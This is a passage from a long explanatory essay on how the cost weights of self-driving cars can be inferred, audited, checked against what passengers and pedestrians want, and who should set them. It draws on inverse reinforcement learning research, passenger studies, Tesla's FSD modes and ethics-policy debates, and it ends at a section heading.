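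Song's weights would be hard to interpret as drivers' values. Some terms, such as a fixed penalty for cutting in and a fixed reward for staying, were set by hand, and every learned weight had to lie between −2 and 2. The training also counted the rare cut-ins more heavily, by a factor tuned between 1.5 and 5, to catch more of them. That is sensible for a car that needs a warning, but it moves the weights away from those that best explain what drivers usually do.

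### Why several cost functions fit the same driving

Even perfect data would not determine the weights. In the extreme case, as Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Alignment Verification*, a cost function's weights are all zero, so every speed has the same cost and any driving is optimal. Rawat and Rust give a less extreme example, in which the reward for each action is based on how often the driver already takes it. This reward fits the driver's behavior perfectly but doesn't explain why the driver behaves that way.

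Pairs of cost functions that both look reasonable are more troubling. Suppose two taxis pass parked vans at 40 km/h. The first has a cost for hitting pedestrians and estimates how likely that is. The second has no such cost, but has a penalty for driving fast past vans. On the streets where both trained, that penalty happens to equal the first taxi's expected harm, so they drive identically. If both move to a street where children often run out, and the first taxi learns of the danger, it slows down and the second does not. Rawat and Rust describe the general version of this problem. As Ng and colleagues showed in 1999, an observer can shift value between an action and what usually follows it without changing the behaviour. But the resulting reward functions predict different behaviour once the consequences of the actions change.

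The auditor also doesn't know how far ahead the car plans. A taxi that brakes late for a crosswalk may have a low accident weight, or it may plan only two seconds ahead. The auditor has to assume how the planner works before inferring its weights. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how wrong assumptions of this kind lead to errors in the inferred rewards.

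How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a unique answer is often unnecessary, because all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same result. Either account of the two taxis will do if the city only wants to predict the taxi's speed on streets it already uses, but if the city wants to know what happens when the company expands to a district with three schools, the answer depends on which account is right.

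The remedy is to watch the car in different conditions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that behaviour in one task can never identify a single reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments determines the rewards, up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) derives similar conditions for two agents that share a reward function but differ in their dynamics. A company that runs the same software in a light car and a heavy van might provide such a pair, and so might one taxi on dry and wet roads. The proofs assume that the observer knows exactly how likely each action is and what follows from it, so in practice an observer would need at least two environments.

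### How to run an audit

The auditor should start with places where only two of the harms matter, because each of those gives one ratio:

| Where to watch | What to vary | Ratio it helps to fix |
|---|---|---|
| A straight country road where the car stays below the limit | How far ahead the car can see | Accident against time |
| A bend with a clear view and nobody near | Radius of the bend | Discomfort against time |
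| A row of parked vans | How often people step out | Harm to pedestrians against time |
| A test track with a dummy or an empty box in the lane | Distance, and whether a vehicle follows | Missed obstacle against needless stop |
| An open road with a low limit | Whether there is a speed camera | Fine against time |

Situations in which a car has to give something up are the most useful for working out its weights. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) gives the example of a car that must merge into the next lane. If the lane is empty, an aggressive car and a defensive one may do the same thing, but if another car is there, they behave differently.

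For each pass, the auditor should log:

- the car's position, speed, acceleration and jerk, ten times a second
- the speed limit, the grip of the road, the light, and how far the car could see
- the positions and speeds of other road users, with a separate count of how often people step out on that street
- the software version, driving mode and speed offset, the number of passengers, and any deadline the car knows of
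- any moment when a human supervisor braked or accelerated, so that the auditor can leave it out
- if the maker cooperates, the probabilities the software estimated and the scores of the plans it rejected

Each observed choice then rules out some weights. A taxi that passes the original vans at 50 km/h rather than 55 or 40 has an accident weight between 33 and 83 million seconds per injury. If it passes a similar row at 55 on a street where people step out half as often, its weight must be below 65 million. If it slows to 40 where people step out one and a half times as often, its weight must be above 56 million. Together, the three choices narrow the range to between 56 and 65 million seconds per injury, without any assumption about slopes.

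The choices can also contradict each other. If the taxi slowed to 40 km/h on the quiet street, its accident weight would have to be above 167 million, but a car that passes the original vans at 50 must have a lower weight. Either the taxi's risk estimates differ from the auditor's, or no single accident weight describes its driving. The probability formula allows for the few contradictions that are normal in noisy driving, but if there are many, the auditor should not report a weight. The auditor can also test the weights by fitting them on some streets and using them to predict speeds on others.

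An auditor needs a separate test to tell a hard limit from a weight. A taxi that slows to 40 km/h for the vans might have a weight of 100 million seconds per injury, or a cap of 50 injuries per billion passes. The auditor can look for a row of vans twice as long where people step out half as often per metre. The risk per pass is the same, but slowing from 50 to 40 km/h adds 8.6 seconds instead of 5. A taxi with the weight would pass this row at 50, while one with the cap would still slow to 40.

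With the maker's help, the test can be much shorter. Brown and colleagues designed a driver's test in which the software ranks pairs of drives and the tester compares its rankings with a person's. In a driving simulator, one test with only six questions correctly sorted every candidate reward function as aligned or misaligned. That experiment used a simulated person, however, and accuracy was 72% in a small pilot with real people's answers. Brown and colleagues also show that a tester who sees only the software's actions can never be certain that it is aligned, since it might act differently the next time.

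From the outside, an auditor can report a range for each ratio under a stated crash curve, rank two cars or two software versions, and show that a car's choices are inconsistent with one another. What the range means depends on the crash curve. If the curve reflects the real risk on the street, the range describes the rate at which the car trades other people's safety for its passengers' time, regardless of the risk its software estimates. The range describes the cost function only if the curve comes from the software's own estimates. Real and estimated risk can differ widely, as they did in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software had not predicted that Elaine Herzberg would be in the car's path. Only the logged probabilities, which the maker holds, can show whether a car's software gave safety too little weight or failed to recognize the danger.

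## Testing the weights against what passengers and other road users want

A taxi's implied weights tell an auditor how it weighs a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's time, but not whether the people affected would agree with that balance. To find out, researchers have to ask them or watch how they react to the driving. Most of the evidence comes from passengers, who are much easier to study than people outside the car.

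### How researchers measure what people want

Surveys are the cheapest method. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* examines which speeds people prefer by having them read scenarios in which an automated car drives someone along various types of road. Answers like these can show whether people want the car to slow down more in rain than its maker assumed. But a preferred speed reflects all the weights at once, and survey participants don't experience the discomfort or lateness that a speed might cause.

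A choice experiment can measure a weight ratio, because people have to give up one thing to get another. Suppose a researcher asks whether the taxi should pass the row of parked vans at 50 or 40 km/h. Anyone who accepts the 5-second delay to prevent 60 serious injuries per billion passes has an accident weight of at least 83 million seconds per injury. The researcher can then vary the delay to find where each person switches. But few people have any feeling for 60 in a billion. If they would give the same answer for 600 in a billion, the inferred weight depends mostly on which figure the researcher put in the question.

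Test rides, in simulators or on real roads, let people judge braking and gaps that they could not judge from a written description. For *How Do Older Passengers of Automated Vehicles Experience Comfort on Road?* (2026), Peng, Öztürk and colleagues interviewed 27 people over 60 after a ride in Delft that was presented as automated but had a human driver. In a simulator, nobody can get hurt or be late for an appointment, so simulator rides reveal the weight people put on comfort, and how dangerous the driving feels, better than the weights they put on accidents and lateness.

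Takeovers and pedal presses come from everyday driving, where the danger and the deadlines are real. A takeover shows that the driver found the car's behaviour unacceptable at that moment, but not which weight was wrong, or whether any was. An expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) links overrides to occupants feeling anxious or uncertain. A press on the accelerator does show that the person wanted to go faster. When nobody touches a pedal, the occupant may be content with the speed, resigned to it or not paying attention.

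### A gentler car than they drive themselves

Engineers who train a car on its owner's driving assume that people want to be driven the way they drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course and, in a later session, rode through parts of it as a passenger in four automated cars. One was cautious, one was aggressive, one copied another participant, and one replayed the student's own driving. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own drive. They scored how defensive each style was from measures such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance and the speed in turns.

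On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each of the four driving tasks, 80 to 93% of them gave their top rating to the car they thought drove most like them, but 46 to 67% picked the wrong car as their own. The style they thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style.

The preference for caution was statistically clear in only two of the four tasks, a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn at a traffic light. In another lane-change task, several students had left more room than even the cautious car did, and the average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. One complained that a car left too much room, not knowing that it was replaying their own drive. The sample was also small and young, and the simulator didn't move.

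Even so, the result is a reason not to infer what passengers want from how they drive. Suppose a woman drives at 55 km/h on a street where she would rather be driven at 50. With a crash exponent of 4, a maker who infers her accident weight from her own driving gets a figure 38% too low. But raising the accident weight may be the wrong correction. A passenger can't anticipate turns as well as a driver can, so she may want a lower speed only because the ride is rough. In that case, the maker should raise the discomfort weight instead, and the car could still drive at 55 on a smooth, straight road.

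A newer experiment gave people finer control. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove on a simulated highway in a real car body mounted on a moving platform. They then used a touchscreen to adjust an automated car until they liked how it accelerated, overtook and kept its distance. They chose a slower, smoother style than their own, with larger gaps and a more central position in the lane.

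Some of that difference probably comes from the software. Participants had no setting for lane position, and software holds the middle of a lane more steadily than a person does, so the more central position is poor evidence of a preference. The lower speeds and larger gaps are better evidence, because participants could change them. Shah and colleagues also report that people's automated styles tended to be the inverse of their manual ones, but a shift shared by everybody could alone produce this, depending on how the researchers standardised the data.

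Other simulator studies had similar results. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a study of steering, people gave their own style mediocre ratings and rated a more passive one higher. They too had trouble recognising their own driving. In a doctoral thesis, Peng found that a defensive style was the most comfortable even for people who score high on sensation seeking, especially on challenging roads.

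Passengers also react to danger outside the car. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated their comfort continuously while a car drove in a calm or a dynamic style, with or without a pedestrian. The pedestrian made no difference to the lowest comfort people reported in the calm style, but caused the worst discomfort in the experiment when the style was dynamic. Some participants said they trusted the calm car more after it had braked in time. A passenger's comfort is therefore a partial measure of a pedestrian's safety, but only when the passenger is looking and can see the pedestrian.

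### Riders with somewhere to go

Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), who use real robotaxis, found the driving overly cautious and said it wasted time. One said that someone in a hurry "definitely wouldn't choose it". Another described a car that stood still for more than 30 minutes. Participants also said the caution made the ride less comfortable, because other drivers cut in and the robotaxi often braked hard. Some questioned whether it should follow every rule rigidly, for example when it has to drive perhaps another kilometre to make a legal U-turn.

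This is consistent with the simulator studies. Participants in a simulator lose nothing by arriving late, so the weight on lateness is close to zero there, and they prefer a slower ride as long as it isn't dull. On a real trip, the same people may want more speed. The students who chose a defensive style in the simulator were also not choosing a car that brakes hard as a precaution. A maker who set the weights from simulator ratings alone would probably build a car that drives too slowly.

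Passengers may also prefer a speed other than the one that feels safest. In a study of autonomous wheelchairs, *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception*, people felt safer at lower speeds but rated a middle speed of 5 km/h highest for convenience and preference. Wheelchair results may not apply to cars, but a questionnaire covering only safety would miss any such preference among car passengers.

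### A dial for trust

Passengers want different things, so one option is to let each of them adjust the car. *Variable Trust Control Setting for Autonomous Vehicle Highway Navigation* (Pickering, Kim and colleagues at Aston University, 2025) proposes a dial with five positions, from "no trust" to "complete trust". The car keeps virtual boundaries around itself, which grow with speed and are based on the stopping distances that British authorities recommend. The "no trust" position lengthens these boundaries by 20%, and "complete trust" shortens them by 20%. At 70 mph (113 km/h), the outermost boundary is about 96 m in the middle position, 115 m with no trust and 77 m with complete trust. The dial can also limit how quickly the car steers.

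Pickering and colleagues tested the dial in a computer simulation in which one automated car overtakes another before a roundabout. The simulation can show how the gaps and the estimated danger change with the dial's setting. It can't test their hypothesis that such a dial makes people trust the car more, because it has no passengers.

The "trust" label is also a problem, because trust is a belief about how well the car drives, but the size of the gap also depends on the weights. Someone who thinks the software is flawless may still dislike being close to a lorry, and would have to select "no trust" to get more room. The "complete trust" setting also gives the people in the other car about 19 m less margin, and they may not trust the self-driving car at all.

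### Learning the weights from how passengers feel

A car could also adjust its weights without a dial. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose cost function penalizes low speed, acceleration, motion sickness and a short time to collision. After every eight drives, each up to a minute long, the software compares pairs of drives by the passenger's average emotion score. It then adjusts the weights on speed, acceleration and sickness to fit the passenger's preference in each pair, but keeps the collision weight fixed.

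Mo and colleagues used three formulas in place of real passengers. The first, Alice, rewards only speed. Bob rewards speed but penalizes acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey also rewards speed, but applies a very large penalty once sickness passes a threshold. Each formula was tested with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. After 256 drives, or a little over four hours of riding, the average emotion score had improved in seven of the nine cases.

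The learned weights are a poor guide to what the passengers value. Bob's formula penalises a given level of sickness equally in all three cases, yet the software learned these weights:

| Bob's susceptibility | Speed | Motion sickness | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.135 | 0.806 | 0.059 |
| Medium | 0.200 | 0.648 | 0.152 |
| High | 0.550 | 0.027 | 0.423 |

When Bob gets sick most easily, the weight on sickness is almost zero. Acceleration causes sickness, so a weight on either one can explain much the same choices. Mo and colleagues warn against reading the weights as estimates of Bob's formula. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with human drivers, and it occurs here even though Bob is simulated with a one-line formula.

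Zoey's case failed for another reason. She wants a hard limit, but a weighted sum can only penalize crossing it. With high susceptibility, one of her four test drives took her just past the threshold for nearly eight seconds, and her average score fell from 0.7 to −33.

Mo and colleagues keep the collision weight fixed so that learning changes only the balance among the passenger's own concerns. But the chosen speed depends on the ratios between weights. The three passenger weights always add up to one, and when Alice's weight on speed rises from 0.33 to 0.97, the ratio of the collision weight to the speed weight falls from 3 to about 1. In the high-susceptibility tests, the closest each car came to a collision was 1.6 seconds on average for Alice's and 3.8 seconds for Bob's. A separate safety check overrode Alice's car 4.3% of the time and Bob's 0.6%. Neither car crashed. To stop a passenger's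 taste for speed from reducing other people's safety, a designer would have to fix the ratio of the collision weight to the speed weight, or cap the risk.

The method also needs a way to measure a real passenger's emotions. Mo and colleagues assume that a monitoring system in the car can do this, but *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* reports that face-reading software did not detect when people felt unsafe, which is the feeling that matters most here.

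### Tesla's five driving modes

Tesla has tried both a speed setting and learned preferences on public roads. Drivers of its FSD (Supervised) in North America could once set a speed offset, such as 10 km/h above the limit, which the car kept to. In October 2025, version 14 replaced this control with five driving modes: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Each mode sets how fast the car drives and how readily it changes lanes and overtakes, but the human supervisor pays any fine.

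In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*, Fred Lambert, a journalist who owns a Tesla, describes how his car drove at 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Quebec. The system was in Standard mode, and he had switched it on less than two minutes earlier to show it to friends. He accepts responsibility for the ticket. He doesn't object to speeding in itself, and used to set an offset of 15 km/h above the limit, which would have held the car to about 65 km/h. Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla driving at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver said that Autopilot had been on. According to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*, the police answered that "driver assistance technology does not replace the driver."

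Owners asked for the old control back. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied on 3 August 2026 that "max speed control is an anti pattern" and that Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences". In software engineering, an anti-pattern is a popular solution that tends to cause more problems than it solves.

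The post contains no argument, but a reasonable one is that a single offset suits few streets. Driving 15 km/h over the limit adds little danger on an empty motorway but a lot beside parked vans, and an owner who sets the offset for the motorway may forget to change it. Basu and colleagues found that preferences vary with the driving task, which an offset can't capture. Their students also couldn't recognise their own driving, which is some reason to doubt that people can describe what they want in a settings menu. Setting an offset also meant instructing the car to break the law by a chosen amount. In Europe, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) opposes Tesla's offset for that reason.

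The owners' main argument is that they pay the fines. One told Elluswamy that Tesla should accept liability for speeding tickets if it chooses the speed. Drivers also know things about fines that a car would be slow to learn. An Electrek reader drives 5 mph over the limit because fines in his area rise steeply at 10 mph over. He can set that preference exactly with an offset from the speed limit, but a car would need to see him react to many different speeds to infer it from his behaviour.

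The modes are also unpredictable. Teslarati says their behaviour changes from one software update to the next, sometimes drastically, and it once recorded Mad Max doing 32 mph in a 35 mph zone. The Teslarati writer, who uses the system for over 72% of his miles, changes modes constantly and worries about tickets even in Standard mode.

Some of the disagreement comes from wrong speed limits rather than from preferences. An Australian owner replied that wrong speed zones were his main reason for switching the system off. In October 2026, Lambert's *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* reported that Tesla was building its own maps to fix problems such as speed limits. A fixed maximum speed would have helped the owner, but an offset would not. If the car uses a limit of 80 km/h on a 50 km/h street, an offset of 15 lets it drive at 95. Learning from the owner's takeovers could make matters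 worse, because the software might mistake obeying the sign for a preference for driving slowly.

Tesla could also combine the approaches by letting the driver choose a maximum speed and using learned preferences below it. Lambert notes that the car already has a speed warning that Tesla could turn back into a limit. The driver could use that hard limit to control the risk of fines, which increase in steps as speed rises, and the car would learn only matters of taste.

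### What a press on the accelerator records

In the post, Elluswamy doesn't say which behaviour Tesla will learn from. The obvious candidates are accelerator presses, takeovers and mode changes, and accelerator presses are the hardest to interpret.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, describes an invented case in which a passenger heading to a station selects "fastest route" in a robotaxi's app and adds a message asking the car not to drive like a tourist. The car slows near a school, and the passenger repeatedly tells it to speed up. The passenger misses the train by three minutes and complains that "fastest" was misleading because the setting changed the route but not the safety margins.

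If the car slowed from 50 to 30 km/h for 200 m by the school, the passenger lost about ten seconds there. The other 170 seconds of the delay had other causes, such as traffic or a late start. But the passenger complained at the school because they could feel the car slowing there. Software that treated each complaint as a preference for higher speed would learn to pass schools faster, and the passenger would still have missed the train.

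Passengers sometimes have good reason to hurry. In the earlier example, a passenger with 17 minutes to reach a train saved an average of 16 minutes of waiting by travelling at 50 km/h instead of 40. If that passenger presses the accelerator, the car should take account of the deadline for that trip, but it shouldn't lower the accident weight for the ride home. Passengers may also press the accelerator because they overestimate the time that speed saves, as many people do, because they are embarrassed about the driver behind, or because the car has misread the speed limit.

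The inferred weight also depends on how the software treats drives in which the owner doesn't intervene. Suppose a supervised car passes the row of vans a hundred times at 40 km/h, except on ten mornings when its owner is late and presses the accelerator to bring it to 55. If the software learns only from the presses, it will infer an accident weight below 33 million seconds per injury, the range in which 55 is the best choice. If it also counts the other 90 passes as agreement, it will infer a weight between 83 and 284 million. But those 90 passes aren't conclusive evidence of agreement, because the owner may not have been paying attention.

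A maker could separate impatience from considered values by asking the owner that evening whether the car should make the same choice next time. The question would come with the facts that speeding up from 40 to 55 saved about five seconds and raised the chance of seriously injuring somebody from 40 to 140 in a billion. If the owner says no, the original choice was impatient. An owner who still wants the higher speed at least knows the risk, although someone else might be the one injured.

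This last difficulty would remain even if passengers thought carefully about every press. In the best-speed example, where half of the harm fell on people outside the car, an occupant who counted only personal costs preferred 57.4 km/h. A car that learned this occupant's preferences perfectly would drive at that speed, although the best speed for society was 50 km/h.

### People who press no pedal

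Lambert's car was travelling at 78 km/h. If a pedestrian had stepped out 15 m ahead, a car going that fast with the taxi's reaction time and brakes would have hit them at about 73 km/h, compared with 32 km/h if it had been driving at the limit. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an average adult hit at 73 km/h is more likely to die than survive. The complaints about the driving modes are about tickets and comfort because they come from people riding in the cars.

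A planner can count people outside the car without waiting for them to complain. The February 2026 study by Tolksdorf and colleagues, which found that a small increase in the car's own risk could buy a larger reduction for others, compared three ways of doing it. They can be written as one formula:

$$J = \alpha\, J_{\text{car}} + (1-\alpha)\, J_{\text{others}}$$

Here $J_{\text{car}}$ is the expected harm to the car and $J_{\text{others}}$ is the expected harm to the road users around it. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 for the egoistic planner, 0 for the altruistic planner and ½ for the collective planner. Each planner is also designed to stay close to a target path and speed.

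$J_{\text{others}}$ depends on what other people can see. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the manoeuvre may be safe by the car's own estimate but still alarm that driver. The planner therefore estimates how well each road user can predict its movements. In one simulated merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other road users could predict it well, and slowed down to use a larger gap behind them when they couldn't. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited.

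Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions, and the rest were merges and stretches of an American highway. The average distance that the car covered shows how much time its passengers gave up:

| Planner | T-junction | Merge | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 52.3 m | 92.6 m | 109.0 m |
| Collective | 51.7 to 52.0 m | 91.6 to 94.2 m | 108.2 to 109.5 m |
| Altruistic | 46.4 to 51.2 m | 91.0 to 99.7 m | 101.4 to 110.0 m |

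The ranges cover three levels of uncertainty about the car's movements. Counting everyone's risk changed the distance by between −1.2% and +1.7%, so passengers lost almost no time and sometimes gained some. The altruistic planner did worst on total risk because it put its own occupants in considerable danger without consistently protecting other road users better than the collective planner did.

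These results are good evidence against using $\alpha = 1$, but they don't show that ½ is the best value, because Tolksdorf and colleagues tested only three values. The other vehicles also never reacted to the car. A T-junction also differs from a row of parked vans, where the car must slow down to make a pedestrian safer, which does delay the passengers.

The study also measures estimated harm, which is only part of what people outside the car care about. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), human drivers who shared a road with an automated car complained of abrupt speed changes. One said the car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Of 13 participants, five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge in front or by overtaking, and seven said they became more conservative. None of Bontempi's four risks covers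 the difficulty other drivers have in predicting the car, which can also raise the risk of a crash if the driver behind decides to get past.

### The social dilemma

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys in which participants wanted other people to buy self-driving cars that minimise total deaths, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. In one survey, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

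The best-speed example has the same structure, though it doesn't involve an unavoidable crash. Suppose everyone rides equally often and shares the harm equally. If everyone switches from 50 to 57.4 km/h, each person saves 1.5 cents per kilometre but bears 3.7 cents of extra harm. But anyone who switches back alone loses 1.5 cents per kilometre. People who mostly walk are even worse off, because they bear the harm and save little or no time.

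The survey answers are a shaky basis for setting weights in everyday driving because they concern certain deaths, whereas the taxi passing the vans chooses between risks of 40 and 100 in a billion. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative survey in Germany that asked about risks instead. Participants used an interactive picture of ordinary traffic situations to choose how an automated car should drive, and so how to share the danger among road users. Their choices differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit others. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be weaker when people consider risks rather than certain deaths.

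That would fit the planning study, in which the collective planner exposed its occupants to slightly more expected harm and almost no delay. But people who accept a risk on a screen don't have to bear it. A better test would offer real robotaxi passengers a slower, more considerate ride and record how many still choose it when they are late.

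## Arguments over who should set the weights

Passengers in a hurry want a car to go faster than people on the pavement do. Philosophers, lawyers and official commissions disagree over whether the maker, each user or the state should set the weights, and whether all cars should share one setting. Many of them write about crashes in which somebody is certain to die, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a taxi choosing between 40 and 50 km/h.

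### The maker

The maker knows the car best. It has the driving records, the simulator and the complete software, so it can test the effect of a new weight before any passenger rides with it. Outsiders could easily misjudge that effect. In the simulations by Distelzweig and colleagues, cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised the average speed by less than 1 km/h.

The manufacturer is also responsible for the result. A German government ethics commission's 2017 rules held manufacturers, rather than occupants, responsible for the safety of automated driving, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). A company that pays for crashes has a reason to prevent them. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) credits manufacturers' legal duty of care with encouraging seat belts and airbags.

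The main objection to letting the maker set the weights is that it sells to passengers, not to pedestrians. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect market pressure to push makers towards cars that favour whoever buys or hires them. Liability corrects this only for harm the maker pays for. In the best-speed example, a maker that counts its passengers' injuries in full but pays for only half of the harm to everyone else would choose 53 km/h, although 50 km/h is best for society. A pedestrian hit by a car obeying the speed limit may also have trouble proving that it should have been going slower.

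The public also can't simply trust makers to report their own failings. Cooper and Levy recall that General Motors hid a defective ignition switch for ten years, and at least 124 people died. Those who want makers to set the weights can answer that outside checks would deal with secrecy while leaving the decision with makers. But *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) reports that some developers said they would rather have clear guidance than decide alone how a car should behave in difficult situations.

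### The user

Contissa and colleagues consider a car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and kill its own occupant. They argue that under criminal law, a human driver who stays on course can plead necessity because the driver's own life is in danger. A programmer who wrote the same choice into the software months earlier was in no danger, and in some legal systems the defence would not cover the programmer. So they would leave the choice to the occupant, whose life is at stake. Their "ethical knob" has three settings: altruistic, impartial and egoistic. A parent could change the setting when a child is on board. They also think people would accept such a car more readily than one with a fixed impartial setting.

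Real crashes involve probabilities, so they add a continuous version. The user gives the passenger's life a weight $x$ between 0 and 1, and a stranger's life gets $1-x$. The car swerves if

$$x\,p_{\text{passenger}} < (1-x)\,p_{\text{stranger}}$$

where $p_{\text{passenger}}$ is the chance that swerving kills the passenger and $p_{\text{stranger}}$ is the chance that staying on course kills the stranger. With $x$ at 0.6 and chances of 50% and 90%, the comparison is 0.30 against 0.36, and the car swerves. With $x$ at 0.95, the car would kill a stranger for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this. They leave each legal system to set the limit on selfishness, and expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

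As it stands, the knob says little about speed, because it weighs one life against another and leaves out time. In the best-speed example, half of the harm falls on passengers and half on other people. If the impartial setting gives both their full weight, turning the knob only moves weight from one half to the other. The total accident cost stays at 10 cents per kilometre, and the best speed stays at 50 km/h at every setting. A knob for speed would have to fix the passenger's weight against time and change only the stranger's:

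| Knob setting $x$ | Stranger's weight, relative to the passenger's | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 47.8 km/h |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 km/h |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 51.9 km/h |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 56.8 km/h |

Turning this knob from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the harm to strangers by 67%. Autonomy is a weak reason to let people choose other people's risks, though it is a good reason to let them choose their own. Reed and colleagues oppose the knob partly because a user's egoistic setting could kill a pedestrian who would have survived under another setting. They add that the maker would still decide what each mode does, so the user would be responsible for behaviour someone else designed.

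Supporters can reply that the law would limit the knob's settings and that selfish users would pay through the premium. But a premium compensates victims afterwards without giving them any say beforehand. A tighter limit also shifts more of the decision from users to whoever sets the limit.

### One setting for everyone

Before proposing the knob, Contissa and colleagues summarise Gogoll and Müller's argument that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. Gogoll and Müller see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them lose when everyone does it. The choice between 50 and 57.4 km/h in the best-speed example has this form. Even a person who would turn the knob to egoistic therefore has a selfish reason to vote for a law that removes it.

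The usual objection to a mandatory setting is that people would refuse to ride in the cars and keep driving themselves, which may be more dangerous. Suppose a human-driven car does three times as much harm as an automated car at 50 km/h, and that with free settings every automated car drives at 57.4 km/h and does 74% more harm than at 50. A mandatory 50 then reduces total harm as long as at least 63% of the people who would have used the faster cars accept the slower ones. The factor of three is invented, and if it were larger, each refusal would do more harm.

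A harder problem is that the dilemma depends on people sharing the gains and the harm about equally. Someone who never rides in a car gains nothing from cars travelling at 57.4 km/h and may want a mandatory 30 km/h. Two passengers can also reasonably disagree about how rough a ride they would accept to save a minute, and neither harms anyone by getting their way. The argument therefore supports a common setting for harm to others, but not for comfort.

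*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and argues for having none. A maker could perhaps avoid settings for rare dilemmas by writing no rule about whom to sacrifice, but it can't avoid them for ordinary driving, because choosing any speed means weighing a shorter trip against greater danger.

### The state, on behalf of the people at risk

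The case for letting the state set the weights is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, and elections are the only say most pedestrians have, since they don't buy the car, turn the knob or sign the taxi company's terms. Reed and colleagues want legislators to enact an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores how good or bad a car's behaviour is. Researchers would develop it, the public would debate it and see its effects in simulation, and a minister would be accountable for the values. An international body could design the framework while each country chose its own numbers, and a car would load the new numbers at the border. Makers could still build a comfortable or a sporty car within those limits.

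Reed and colleagues regretted that no legislature had enacted such a function when they wrote. The weights would also be hard to transfer between cars, because a weight such as Yu and colleagues' $\lambda$ has meaning only within its own planner. And legislators can make mistakes, as the American states may have done when they raised their speed limits in 1987. Reed and colleagues reply that governments can revise the function as evidence comes in, and that voters can remove a minister but not a carmaker.

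Public bodies have so far produced principles instead of weights. The German commission's best-known rule requires a "positive balance of risks", meaning that authorities should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's report helped prepare for Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act.

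This rule gives makers a lot of freedom over speed. Suppose an automated car causes half as many deaths as human drivers when both travel at 50 km/h, and deaths grow with the fourth power of speed. The car could drive at up to 59 km/h before it caused as many deaths as humans driving at 50 km/h. The maker could use the whole safety gain to shorten trips and still almost meet the rule.

A stricter safety benchmark would require a lower speed. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. The same car would have to slow to 42 km/h to be four times as safe, and to 19 km/h to be a hundred times as safe. Whoever sets the benchmark therefore also sets the car's speed, even if the rule doesn't mention speed.

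Koopman and Widen mainly object that a total can hide who gets hurt. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths, but kill only children getting on or off school buses. In 2020, a European Commission expert group had tried to prevent harm from being shifted from one group to another in this way. The first of its twenty recommendations was that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. The fifth went further and suggested that cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. A planner that followed this suggestion might give a cyclist's injury more weight than a passenger's.

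The first recommendation only works if someone lists the categories in advance, because with enough categories, at least one, such as elderly cyclists at dusk, will look worse off by chance. The expert group didn't expect officials to impose its recommendations mechanically, and called for public deliberation to work out the details.

### Showing policymakers the trade

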